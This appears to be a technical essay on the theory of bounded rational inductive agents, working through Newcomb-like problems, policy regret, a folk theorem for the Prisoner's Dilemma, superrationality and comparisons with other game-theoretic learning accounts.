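The BRIA standard can even exclude the best way to randomise. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that takes the sure option with probability 3/4 earns 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.5625 on average, more than the 0.5 it would get from the sure option alone. But the trick option yields 3/4 on average when this agent takes it. Hypotheses that promise slightly less than 3/4 for that option would pass their tests, and a BRIA that covers them would have to earn about 3/4 overall. The agent earns only 0.5625, so it isn't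 a BRIA. Oesterheld and colleagues criticise regret minimisation for not requiring a learner to use randomness well. The example shows that this criticism applies in part to their own standard, though a BRIA can at least do well without randomising.

### The dispute between evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, and the two main decision theories give opposite answers. Evidential decision theory ranks options by the reward one should expect *given that* one takes them. Since players who take only the closed box usually find a million dollars in it, the theory recommends taking that box alone. Causal decision theory ranks options by what they would bring about and holds fixed whatever the choice can't influence. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both, which adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains.

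Oesterheld and colleagues say that in simple problems of this kind BRIAs generally act in line with evidential decision theory. This is because a BRIA tests a hypothesis using only the rewards that followed when it took the recommended option, and these are the rewards that matter to an evidential decision theorist. For example, a BRIA learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. If the payoffs are scaled so that the largest conceivable prize, $1,001,000, equals 1, taking one box pays about 0.999 and taking both pays about 0.001.

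A BRIA still reasons quite differently from an evidential decision theorist, who starts with a probability for each outcome given each option and then maximises expected reward. A BRIA needs no such probabilities, though it does as well as an expected-reward maximiser when the average payoffs are easy to compute. According to the 2023 paper, the philosophical literature has not produced a formal account of where the conditional probabilities in Newcomb-like problems should come from. The five-and-ten problem shows that these probabilities can be badly wrong for an option the agent never takes, whereas a BRIA learns about such options by testing them.

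A causal decision theorist can accept every number in the table above and still recommend the second option. At any *p*, that option is worth *p*/4 more than the first, so an agent that takes the first loses *p*/4. The regret of *p*²/4 is this loss multiplied by the probability *p* of taking the first option. Agents that always take the first option earn more because the predictor has made both of their options more valuable. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends this view of the original problem, holding that taking both boxes is rational and taking one is irrational, even though most people who take both leave with $1,000 and almost all who take one leave with a million.

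This reply addresses the charge that a low reward discredits regret minimisation, not the question of whether a theory may assume private randomness. It is also less convincing in the problem from which the Simplified Adversarial Offer takes its name. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes that problem. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy.

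Suppose the seller's predictions are right three times out of four. She cannot have predicted that the buyer would take both boxes, so the buyer must consider at least one of them at least 50% likely to contain $3. A causal decision theorist therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it for $1. But the box the buyer chooses contains money only when the seller was wrong, so it holds $0.75 on average, for an average loss of $0.25.

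In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can blame a poor result on what the predictor put in the boxes. Here the buyer could have refused both boxes and lost nothing. The two authors point out that if causal decision theorists voluntarily lose money in a Newcomb-like problem, other people have a reason to put them in that situation. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* describes another version, in which the buyer can pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid the offer. A buyer who expects to lose 25 cents would find this a good deal, even though turning down the boxes later is free.

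### Counting the environment's reaction

Researchers studying regret had noticed a related problem before the BRIA paper. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argued that the usual definition of regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the learner's earlier choices. The definition compares the learner with someone who takes different options while the environment keeps reacting to the learner's original ones, a position nobody could be in. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for this kind of regret against an adaptive adversary.

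Arora and his co-authors show how a learner could exploit the definition of regret by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that after one particular action, the environment makes every option worthless in the next round. A learner that repeats this action earns nothing, but its regret stops growing because no alternative would have earned anything in those rounds either.

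They propose *policy regret* instead. It compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by taking the same option from the first round onwards, with the environment reacting to those choices. Suppose, for instance, that the predictor in the paper's Newcomb problem simply expects the agent to repeat its last choice:

| Agent's choice in the previous round | First option pays | Second option pays |
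|---|---|---|
| First option | 3/4 | 1 |
| Second option | 1/4 | 1/4 |

An agent that always takes the second option has no regret in the usual sense, since the second option never gives a lower reward than the first. It earns 1/4 per round. If it had always taken the first option, it would soon have earned 3/4 per round, so its policy regret is about 1/2 per round. A BRIA may also keep earning only 1/4 per round, because it is myopic. After a round in which it took the second option, neither option gives a reward above 1/4, and any hypothesis that predicts more fails its tests.

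For environments where rewards depend on only a fixed number of past choices, Arora and colleagues have the learner take the same option for a whole block of rounds and treat the block's average reward as the result of a single round. With blocks of 100 rounds in the example, the first option averages at least 0.745 and the second at most 0.2575, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can recognise the better one. Learning takes longer, however. If an algorithm's usual regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds *T*, its policy regret with this method grows at most like *T*^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are roughly 1,000 and 10,000.

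No method works when the environment's memory is unlimited. Suppose a learner takes some option in the first round with probability 1/2. If it does, every option gives a reward of 0 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every option gives a reward of 1. On average, the learner misses about half of the total reward it could have received. Its regret in the usual sense is 0, because all options give the same reward within each round.

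Policy regret therefore answers the Newcomb objection when the environment reacts to the agent's past actions. A predictor that reads the agent's program is harder to handle. If a program always chooses the second option, policy regret compares it with a history in which the first option was used every time. In that history, the predictor would still read the same program and set *p* to 0, so the first option would still be worth only 1/4, and the program's policy regret would be 0. To count the missing 1/2, one has to ask what a different *program* would have earned. Policy regret also relies on more imaginary rewards than ordinary regret, because it needs whole histories that never happened. Oesterheld and colleagues set out to avoid such rewards.

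*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about environments that depend on the agent's whole policy. In these environments, learners that estimate the value of each action can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one that remains the best choice once the environment expects it. Always taking the first option in the paper's Newcomb problem is not ratifiable, because an agent expected to do so would get 1 from the second option. A learner that tries the second option in rare random experiments will discover this and move away from the policy that yields 3/4. A deterministic BRIA can stay with that policy because the predictor foresees its experiments and ensures that they yield 1/4.

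## Setting two agents against each other in a game

A predictor that foresees an agent's tests also controls what the agent learns from them. Two BRIAs that play a game can have the same kind of control over each other, so they may learn to cooperate in almost every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma or to defect in almost every round. Both outcomes follow from Theorem 5 in the 2023 paper, a result that Oesterheld and colleagues call a folk theorem.

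The theorem has two halves:

1. Take any game, any list of hypotheses for each player and any correlated strategy profile that is *strictly individually rational*, meaning that it gives each player more than their pure maximin. Some pair of BRIAs then covers these lists and, in the limit, plays a profile as close to the chosen one as we like. The share of rounds in which each pair of actions occurs converges to that pair's probability in the nearby profile.
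2. If the players' lists contain at least the simplest hypotheses, which a deterministic program can compute in constant time, each BRIA earns at least its pure maximin on average in the limit.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pure maximin is 0.25 for both players. The table applies the theorem to five patterns of play.

| Pattern of play | Player 1 averages | Player 2 averages | Can BRIAs come close to it? |
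|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |
| They take turns defecting while the other cooperates | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Both cooperate in half the rounds, and only player 1 defects in the other half | 0.875 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates | 1 | 0 | No |
| Both always defect | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes, through nearby patterns that pay slightly more |

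The third row shows that the outcome can be unfair. Player 1 can defect against a cooperating player 2 in almost two-thirds of all rounds, as long as both cooperate in the other rounds, because player 2 then still averages more than 0.25.

The second half of the theorem follows from Theorem 3, the guarantee for options with a sure payoff, because defecting always yields at least 0.25. In other games, the same argument works with the action whose worst payoff is highest. The argument requires no assumptions about the other player, so a BRIA has this guarantee even against an opponent that wants to harm it.

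### Two agents that cooperate in nine rounds out of ten

To prove the first half, Oesterheld and colleagues describe how to build a suitable pair of agents. Suppose the target is mutual cooperation. Before each round, a random draw that both players can see selects one of five kinds of round:

| Kind of round | Share of rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
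| Ordinary | 90% | cooperates | cooperates | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Player 1 tests cooperation | 2.5% | cooperates | defects | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 tests defection | 2.5% | defects | defects | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Player 2 tests cooperation | 2.5% | defects | cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 tests defection | 2.5% | defects | defects | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whenever one player runs a test, the other punishes that player by choosing the action that gives them the lowest payoff, which in this game is always defection. Both players estimate 0.5 in every round, whatever the draw.

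Neither player overestimates. Player 1's average reward is

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.025 × (0 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.675 + 0.0375 = 0.7125,

and player 2's is the same by symmetry. Each player therefore earns 0.2125 more per round than it estimates.

The players also have to cover every hypothesis on their lists. They never reject a hypothesis that promises 0.5 or less, so it needs no tests. A hypothesis that promises more has to fail its tests, and the punishments ensure that it does:

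- **"Defect, promise 0.6."** When player 1 tests this hypothesis, player 2 defects too. The reward is 0.25, so the record falls by 0.35 per test.
- **"Cooperate, promise 0.7."** When player 1 tests this one, player 2 defects and player 1 gets 0. The record falls by 0.7 per test, although the hypothesis would keep its promise in any ordinary round, where cooperating pays 0.75.

In 1,000 rounds, player 1 tests each of these hypotheses about 25 times, which brings their records to about −8.75 and −17.5. Both records keep falling at this rate, so player 1 may reject both hypotheses forever.

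A more sophisticated hypothesis does no better. Player 1 rejects only promises above 0.5 and never gets more than 0.25 in its own test rounds, so every test lowers the hypothesis's record by more than 0.25. Suppose a hypothesis makes a high promise only once in 10,000 rounds and keeps changing its recommendation. The draw selects a test of the recommended action in one out of 40 such cases, so player 1 tests the promise about once in 400,000 rounds, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. The construction therefore works for any lists of hypotheses, as long as no hypothesis can predict the draw.

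The agents can get closer to full cooperation by testing less. If ordinary rounds make up 99.9% of rounds and each kind of test 0.025%, each player averages 0.749625. This construction only approaches the chosen profile because the share of test rounds stays above zero. Letting that share shrink over time could leave some hypotheses without enough tests. For example, if the chance of a test in round *n* were 1/*n*, and a hypothesis made high promises only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent would test it at most twice on average but go on rejecting it forever.

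For a general game, the proof sets each player's estimate above its pure maximin but below the target profile's payoff multiplied by the share of ordinary rounds. In the example, any estimate between 0.25 and 0.675 works. The printed proof understates the players' average overestimation because it ignores the lower payoffs in the test rounds. It would put the figure at no more than 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, but the correct value is −0.2125. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because an estimate below 0.675 is low enough even if the test rounds have a payoff of zero.

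### What keeps the agents cooperating

In an ordinary round, either player would get 1 instead of 0.75 by defecting. Neither ever does, and the BRIA standard assigns no reward to a choice the agent didn't make. Each player gets 1 for defecting in the 2.5% of rounds when the other tests cooperation, but it doesn't count these rounds as its own tests. It tests defection only in rounds when the other player also defects.

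Cooperating also earns more outside the tests. In 90% of all rounds, player 1 cooperates and gets 0.75, but it is free to select its evidence and leaves these rounds out of its tests. If it had to count every round in which it cooperates, the average reward for cooperating would be 0.675/0.925, or about 0.73. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.72 would then pass its tests, and player 1 would have to estimate at least 0.72 in almost every round. Since it earns only 0.7125 on average, it would overestimate and no longer be a BRIA.

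The shared schedule is just as important. Suppose player 1 chose its test rounds privately and in advance, and player 2 went on cooperating in 90% of them. Defecting in those rounds would yield 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925 on average. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 would exceed its promise by an average of 0.025 per test, so player 1 could reject it only finitely often. Player 1 would therefore have to earn at least 0.9 on average, which it could do only by defecting in most rounds.

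The hypotheses, by contrast, must not be able to predict the schedule. Suppose one of them could predict which rounds were ordinary, and only in those rounds recommended defecting and promised 1. Player 1 would reject it 90% of the time but would never defect in a round where it promised anything, so its record could not fall. Oesterheld and colleagues let the players randomise for simplicity, and say in a footnote that algorithmic randomness would also work. For instance, two deterministic agents could take their schedule from the same sequence of digits, if those digits were too hard for the hypotheses to predict.

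The theorem uses the *pure* maximin because the punishing player also knows, from the shared schedule, which action the other is about to test. In the coin game, where player 1 gets 1 if the two coins match, suppose player 2 gets 1 if they don't. Player 1 could average 0.5 by tossing a coin that player 2 can't predict. But whenever player 1 is scheduled to test heads or tails, player 2 can show the opposite. Player 1 then gets 0 in every test, even if the hypothesis under test chose its recommendation by a private coin toss. The two agents can therefore settle into a pattern in which the coins match in only about a tenth of the rounds, and player 1 still counts as rational by the BRIA standard.

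The constant estimate of 0.5 also helps player 1 meet the standard. It is too high in player 1's test rounds, which pay 0 or 0.25, and too low in ordinary rounds, which pay 0.75. The ban on overestimation applies only to the average, so the surplus from ordinary rounds makes up for the shortfall in the tests. If player 1 instead estimated each round's reward exactly, it would fail the standard in this construction. It would estimate 0 whenever it tested cooperation, and in those rounds it would reject the hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.25. It could never gather evidence against this hypothesis, because defecting always pays at least 0.25.

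This differs from the retaliation that sustains cooperation in the usual folk theorems for repeated games, because the draw determines when player 2 punishes, regardless of what player 1 did in earlier rounds.

### Almost always defecting

The same construction can keep the agents close to mutual defection. If both players always defect, each gets exactly 0.25, which equals the pure maximin. The first half of the theorem requires each player to get more than that, and a little cooperation is enough to meet this condition.

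Suppose 98% of rounds are ordinary, and in every 100 of these the players both defect 96 times and both cooperate four times. Ordinary rounds then pay 0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.27 on average. The other 2% are the same four kinds of test round as before, at 0.5% each. Each player averages 0.98 × 0.27 + 0.005 × 1.5, or about 0.272, and estimates 0.26 in every round. Both players defect in about 95% of all rounds.

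These agents meet the BRIA standard for the same reasons as the cooperative pair. "Defect, promise 0.6" again loses 0.35 per test, and "cooperate, promise 0.7" again loses 0.7. Tests of these two hypotheses therefore give the same results in a pair that almost always cooperates as in one that almost always defects. Each agent in the defecting pair earns about 0.48 less per round than if both always cooperated, but neither has to discover this, because whenever one tests cooperation, the other defects.

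### Two identical agents

The punishments require the players to act differently from each other at certain times, which two exact copies of a deterministic agent cannot do. Suppose both copies have the same hypotheses in the same order, the same allowances and the same rule for breaking ties, and neither receives private information. They make the same choice in round 1. Because the Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric, they also receive the same reward and update their accounts in the same way. They therefore enter round 2 in identical states and make the same choice again, as they do in every later round.

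Only two of the game's four outcomes can then occur. A player gets 0.75 whenever it cooperates and 0.25 whenever it defects. Cooperating therefore guarantees 0.75, so by Theorem 3 each agent must average at least 0.75 in the limit if the class contains the hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.75. An agent that defects in a share *f* of rounds averages 0.75 − *f*/2, so *f* must shrink to zero, and the copies cooperate with limit frequency 1.

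Oesterheld described this case to Filan, though the 2023 paper does not spell it out. A hypothesis might recommend defecting, which would exploit the other player if that player cooperated. But the hypothesis can win the auction in one agent only when its copy wins in the other, so both players then get the payoff for mutual defection.

The table shows two copies that use the auction with the allowance 1/(*n*·*i*²). The first hypothesis on the list recommends defecting, promises 1, and wins the opening tie. The second recommends cooperating and promises 0.75.

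| Round | Bid for defecting | Bid for cooperating | Both players | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | defect (tie) | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.250 | defect | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.375 | defect | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.458 | defect | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.521 | cooperate | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.700 | 0.750 | cooperate | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.867 | 0.750 | defect | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.393 | 0.750 | cooperate | 0.75 |

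The first hypothesis spends its early wealth on bids that bring in only 0.25 each. After round 7, it saves up enough allowance to win again in rounds 12, 20, 33 and 55. In the long run, each wait is about 1.65 times as long as the one before. The copies defect only about 30 times in the first million rounds.

### Hofstadter's superrational players

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued for cooperation between like-minded players 40 years earlier. In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he described a letter he had sent to twenty friends. Each friend had to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. The friends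 could not consult one another.

Hofstadter's argument starts from the premise that valid reasoning leads everyone who follows it to the same conclusion. Two schoolchildren in different parts of the country who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without communicating. If reason alone determines the right choice in the game, it must determine the same choice for all twenty players. They will then either all cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get $19 each. A player who sees this should cooperate, even if the others have already sealed their answers in envelopes.

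Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. His friends did not behave this way. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, explained that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory. Hofstadter agreed that players should defect if they consider their decisions independent, but he denied that the decisions of players who reason alike are independent.

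Identical BRIAs reach the outcome Hofstadter wanted, but they need many rounds to do it, whereas his players had a single round and could only reason about one another. None of the BRIAs' hypotheses has to mention the other player. An agent only has to notice that cooperating brings 0.75 and defecting brings 0.25. This fits a more general result in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018), that an agent that learns this way ends up following evidential decision theory. The rewards the agent observes are the same whether or not its choice *causes* the other player's choice.

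According to Demski, who co-wrote the BRIA paper, Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality and mostly explained it through examples. Demski draws from them the principle that players in a symmetric game should reason as if they controlled each other's policy. Identical deterministic BRIAs behave as though they followed this principle in every symmetric game. Suppose both players get *v* when both take some action *a*. For the copies, *a* always yields *v*, so by Theorem 3 they must average at least *v*. This holds for whichever shared action yields the highest reward.

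That payoff is never below the pure maximin. If both players take the action with the best worst case, each gets at least that worst case, and the best shared action pays at least as much. Fourny (2017) proved a corresponding result without learning, namely that superrational strategy profiles in symmetric games are individually rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff is strictly higher than the pure maximin, so the first half of Theorem 5 also covers the superrational outcome. Under the theorem, this outcome is one of many possibilities, but identical deterministic agents must converge to it.

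Acting alike can also do harm. Suppose two people walking towards each other in a corridor each get 1 if they step to different sides of the corridor, and 0 if they step to the same side and collide. Identical deterministic agents always collide, so they earn 0 forever. They still meet the BRIA standard, because 0 is the most that either could guarantee with a fixed action. Hofstadter's column contains a larger version of this problem, in which twenty people can each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody gets anything if more than one of them writes. He concluded that superrational players should each roll a twenty-sided die and write only if a particular number comes up, which gives each of them a chance of almost 2% of winning. Their dice can land differently even though they all follow the same rule, but deterministic copies have no way to act differently from each other.

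### When the agents are not exact copies

Private randomness helps in the corridor, but it undermines cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each copy tosses its own coins and cooperates with probability *p*. A player that defects gets *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.25 on average, while one that cooperates gets *p* × 0.75. Defecting gets more at every *p*, so hypotheses that recommend it do better in honest tests, even though both players do best at *p* = 1. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes the same effect in language models, where training reinforces defection because copies choose their moves independently.

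A hypothesis can do this without an actual coin. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a hypothesis that recommends defecting or not based on the value of a single pixel in the agent's view of a wall. If the two agents see different walls, the hypothesis can make one agent defect while the other cooperates. It then earns 1, keeps any promise it made and gains influence. The same hypothesis is also in the other agent's market and profits in the same way, so cooperation breaks down for both agents.

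Programs that check for an exact match are fragile for a different reason. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) mentions IsMe-Bot, which recognises only its own code and so defects against an equivalent program written in another programming language, or even in a slightly different style. Identical BRIAs don't have this weakness, because they never inspect each other's code. If they carry out the same computation, they act alike and learn to cooperate even when they run in different languages.

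The same paper studies FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate after reading each other's code once if the limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that the proof they need exists. BRIAs don't need access to the other player's code, but their choices must match.

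It is hard to say how closely the two agents have to match. Filan asked what would happen if one agent listed its hypotheses in a different order, and Oesterheld replied that even this was hard to predict. Reordering changes the allowances and therefore the timing of the tests, so one agent may try defecting while the other is still cooperating. In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, but the hypotheses were relatively simple and none was meant to coordinate with its counterpart in the other agent.

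Oesterheld suggested that hypotheses could request tests at particular times, so that tests in the two markets would coincide. The BRIA standard permits this, although the basic auction does not include it. If both agents tested defection in the same rounds, each test would yield 0.25, as it does between exact copies. If they also tested cooperation in the same rounds, those tests would yield 0.75, and a hypothesis that promised slightly less than 0.75 could win in both markets. Oesterheld was still unsure whether agents could reach this outcome without a designer first tuning the markets to be almost exact copies.

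## Judging what the game theorem says about equilibrium

Theorem 5 proves that *some* pairs of BRIAs cooperate in almost every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But BRIAs don't cooperate in general, and their cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

The theorem refutes the claim about BRIAs in general. Whatever hypotheses are on the two players' lists, some pair of BRIAs mostly cooperates and another pair mostly defects. The theorem guarantees only that each player averages at least their pure maximin.

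In some games, this guarantee determines what both players earn. Suppose the two payoffs always add up to 1, player 1 has an action that never pays less than 0.6, and player 2 has one that never pays less than 0.4. The two guaranteed amounts also add up to 1, so any two BRIAs average 0.6 and 0.4 in the limit.

Even the claim about some BRIAs is narrower than it sounds, because an agent is a BRIA only relative to the rewards it faces, and the proof uses agents built for one particular partner. In the cooperative pair of the previous section, player 2 estimates 0.5 in every round and follows a random schedule that ignores what player 1 does. Against an opponent that always defects, the same program would still cooperate in 92.5% of rounds and earn nothing in them. It would average about 0.02 per round while estimating 0.5, so it would not be a BRIA. An agent that runs the auction is a BRIA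 against every opponent, but Theorem 5 doesn't show what two such agents do when they play each other.

The cooperative pair is not in equilibrium either. If player 1 always defected while player 2 kept to the schedule, player 1 would average

0.9 × 1 + 0.025 × (0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.94375

instead of 0.7125. The BRIA standard allows player 1 to pass up this gain forever.

### The paper's claim about Nash equilibrium

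In their conclusion, Oesterheld and colleagues write that they demonstrated the theory's usefulness "by using it to justify Nash equilibrium play". No theorem in the paper does this. The appendices add full proofs and further results on random payoffs, but nothing on Nash equilibrium. The abstract is more accurate because it describes a folk theorem about the strategies that BRIAs *can* converge to.

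The conclusion lists as an open question whether the frequencies of BRIAs' actions converge to mixed Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, the players may choose at random. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random draw assigns each player an action, and neither player can gain by deviating after learning their own. Theorem 5 already shows that such convergence does not hold for all BRIAs. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a payoff 0.25 higher than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium of either kind is constant mutual defection, and the cooperative pair stays far from it.

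The conclusion probably dates from an earlier draft. When Filan recalled a result that BRIAs with rich enough hypotheses eventually play a Nash equilibrium, Oesterheld replied that different versions of the paper give different results under different assumptions. One result leads to Nash equilibrium and another is the folk theorem. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about random strategies, may be another leftover. The appendix states it just before the proof of Theorem 5, but the proof never uses it.

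Theorem 5 covers Nash equilibria in a weak sense. No player in a Nash equilibrium gets less than their pure maximin, because they could switch to the action that guarantees it. If some other outcome gives both players more than their pure maximin, mixing a small share of that outcome into the equilibrium produces a pattern of play that some BRIAs can approach. But the theorem applies in the same way to outcomes that are not equilibria, so it gives no reason to expect Nash play in particular.

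A real justification of equilibrium would need a condition that rules out the other outcomes. Oesterheld told Filan that hypotheses in different agents may come to act independently of each other, which breaks up cooperation. Filan suggested that the right theorem would sort agents by whether they meet such a condition. Oesterheld said he was still unsure what the correct conclusion was.

A simple version of the condition follows from the paper's results. Suppose each player draws a new action in every round, using private coins and fixed probabilities. Defecting then has a higher average payoff than cooperating, whatever the probabilities. By Theorem 8, the result on random payoffs, player 1's average payoff must be at least as high as the average payoff from defecting, so player 1 must defect with probability 1. The same holds for player 2.

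In any other game, two BRIAs that play independently with fixed probabilities must each earn as much as their best action would earn against the other's probabilities, so their play is a Nash equilibrium. But the argument assumes that they play this way, and the difficult part is to show that they would ever come to do so.

### Matching pennies

The guarantee that holds for every pair can be very weak. In matching pennies, the coin game from the previous section, player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Both have a pure maximin of 0, so the theorem allows any split of the payoffs that gives each player a positive payoff. The table shows a pair of BRIAs in which player 1 gets a tenth.

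| Kind of round | Share of rounds | Player 1 averages | Player 2 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary; the coins match once in every 12 | 96% | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| Player 1 tests heads or tails | 2% | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 tests heads or tails | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| All rounds | 100% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Player 1 can estimate 0.05 in every round without overestimating. A hypothesis that recommends heads and promises 0.5 loses 0.5 in every test, so player 1 may reject it forever.

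A regret minimiser with private randomness could not end up in this position. One side of player 2's coin comes up in at least half of the rounds, so player 1 would have earned at least 0.5 per round by always showing that side. A learner whose average regret goes to zero must do at least as well in the limit. If both players are such learners, each earns exactly 0.5 per round in the limit, because the payoffs add up to 1.

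Player 1 would avoid the poor result above if given a third option, in which a machine tosses the coin after both players have chosen. Player 2 could not react to the toss, and the option would yield 0.5 on average. By Theorem 8, a BRIA that has this option must average at least 0.5. However, the BRIA standard does not require a designer to include it.

Adding the option doesn't require assuming that private randomness exists. If player 2 could foresee the machine's tosses, the option would yield less, and the agent would not have to expect 0.5 from it.

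### How other theories treat the same games

Game theorists have several older accounts of how players come to cooperate or reach an equilibrium. These accounts differ in what the players know and in whether they care about later rounds.

| Theory | How a player chooses | What the theory establishes | Lasting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIAs | Follows hypotheses that keep their promises | Some pairs approach any outcome that gives both players more than the pure maximin | Possible |
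| Fictitious play | Responds to the other player's past frequencies | Frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium in some games | No |
| Regret learning | Shifts towards advice that would have earned more | In the limit, no fixed action would have earned more | No |
| Bayesian learning | Predicts the other's strategy and plans ahead | Play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, if each player's beliefs allow for the other's real strategy | Possible if the future matters enough |
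| Reflective oracles | Plans ahead with help from an idealised device | Suitable beliefs exist for a very large class of strategies | Possible if the future matters enough |
| Folk theorem for repeated games | Picks a strategy for all rounds at once | Every outcome above a certain minimum is an equilibrium for patient players | Possible if the future matters enough |
| Program equilibrium | Submits a program that reads the other's program | Cooperation can be an equilibrium of a single round | Possible |

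In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts how often the other has taken each action and picks the best response to those frequencies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response whatever the frequencies are, so both players defect as soon as they use the rule. Also in 1951, Julia Robinson proved that the frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Lloyd Shapley later found a game with three actions per player in which the frequencies cycle forever.

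Regret learners also have to defect. Each round of cooperation adds 0.25 to a player's regret about not always defecting, so average regret can go to zero only if the share of cooperation does. In general, the joint frequencies of the players' actions approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are probability distributions over joint actions in which no player would do better, on average, by committing to one fixed action before the joint action is drawn. This follows almost directly from the definition of regret, because a player with low average regret could not have earned much more with any fixed action against the other player's actual choices. The frequencies need not settle on a single equilibrium in the set.

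Oesterheld told Filan that people sometimes use such results to argue that rational agents should play a Nash equilibrium. He objected that the definition of regret already contains the idea behind Nash equilibrium. Both compare what a player earned with what a different action would have earned, holding the other player's actions fixed. This comparison protects a regret learner from the one-tenth share in matching pennies, but it also forces the learner to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The BRIA standard leaves the comparison out, so it permits both cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the one-tenth share in matching pennies.

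### Bayesian players and the grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a stronger convergence result for players who assign probabilities to each other's possible strategies, update them after every round and choose the best plan for the rest of the game. The result requires each player to initially give positive probability to the other's true strategy, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a *grain of truth*. When it holds, the players' predictions become accurate and their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies (summarised in Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*).

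The initial probability can be tiny. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the total prediction error is at most proportional to the logarithm of one divided by that probability, so cutting the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound. The BRIA auction can be far more sensitive to where a good hypothesis stands on its list, because it can test advice only by following it, whereas a Bayesian player can check every prediction about the other player's moves against the same observed move.

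The difficulty is to find beliefs that contain a grain of truth about *both* players. Suppose player 1 lists the strategies player 2 might use and works out the best plan against them. Player 2's list of strategies to expect may not include this plan. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs and therefore player 2's best plan, which may now be missing from player 1's list, and so on. Each player's list must include the other player's best plan, given the other player's list. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, report that researchers had found such lists only for small classes of strategies and had proved several impossibility results.

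BRIAs face a similar obstacle, because an agent generally can't belong to the class of hypotheses it covers. But the guarantees hold even if no hypothesis describes the other player. For example, if a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises a reward of 0.25, defecting earns at least that much against every opponent, including one more complex than anything on the agent's list. The BRIA theory therefore avoids the grain of truth problem, but in exchange its conclusion about what the players will do is much weaker.

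Reflective oracles solve the problem in another way. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the same device. Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute explained that the device avoids paradoxes by answering at random in the cases that would cause them.

For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, and at that threshold the oracle may give either answer.

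Wyeth and colleagues use this device to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as the best plans of Bayesian players with any reasonable initial beliefs over the class. Such players therefore have a grain of truth about each other, and in a known repeated game they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that the equilibrium can be mixed, since nothing requires a Bayesian player to randomise.

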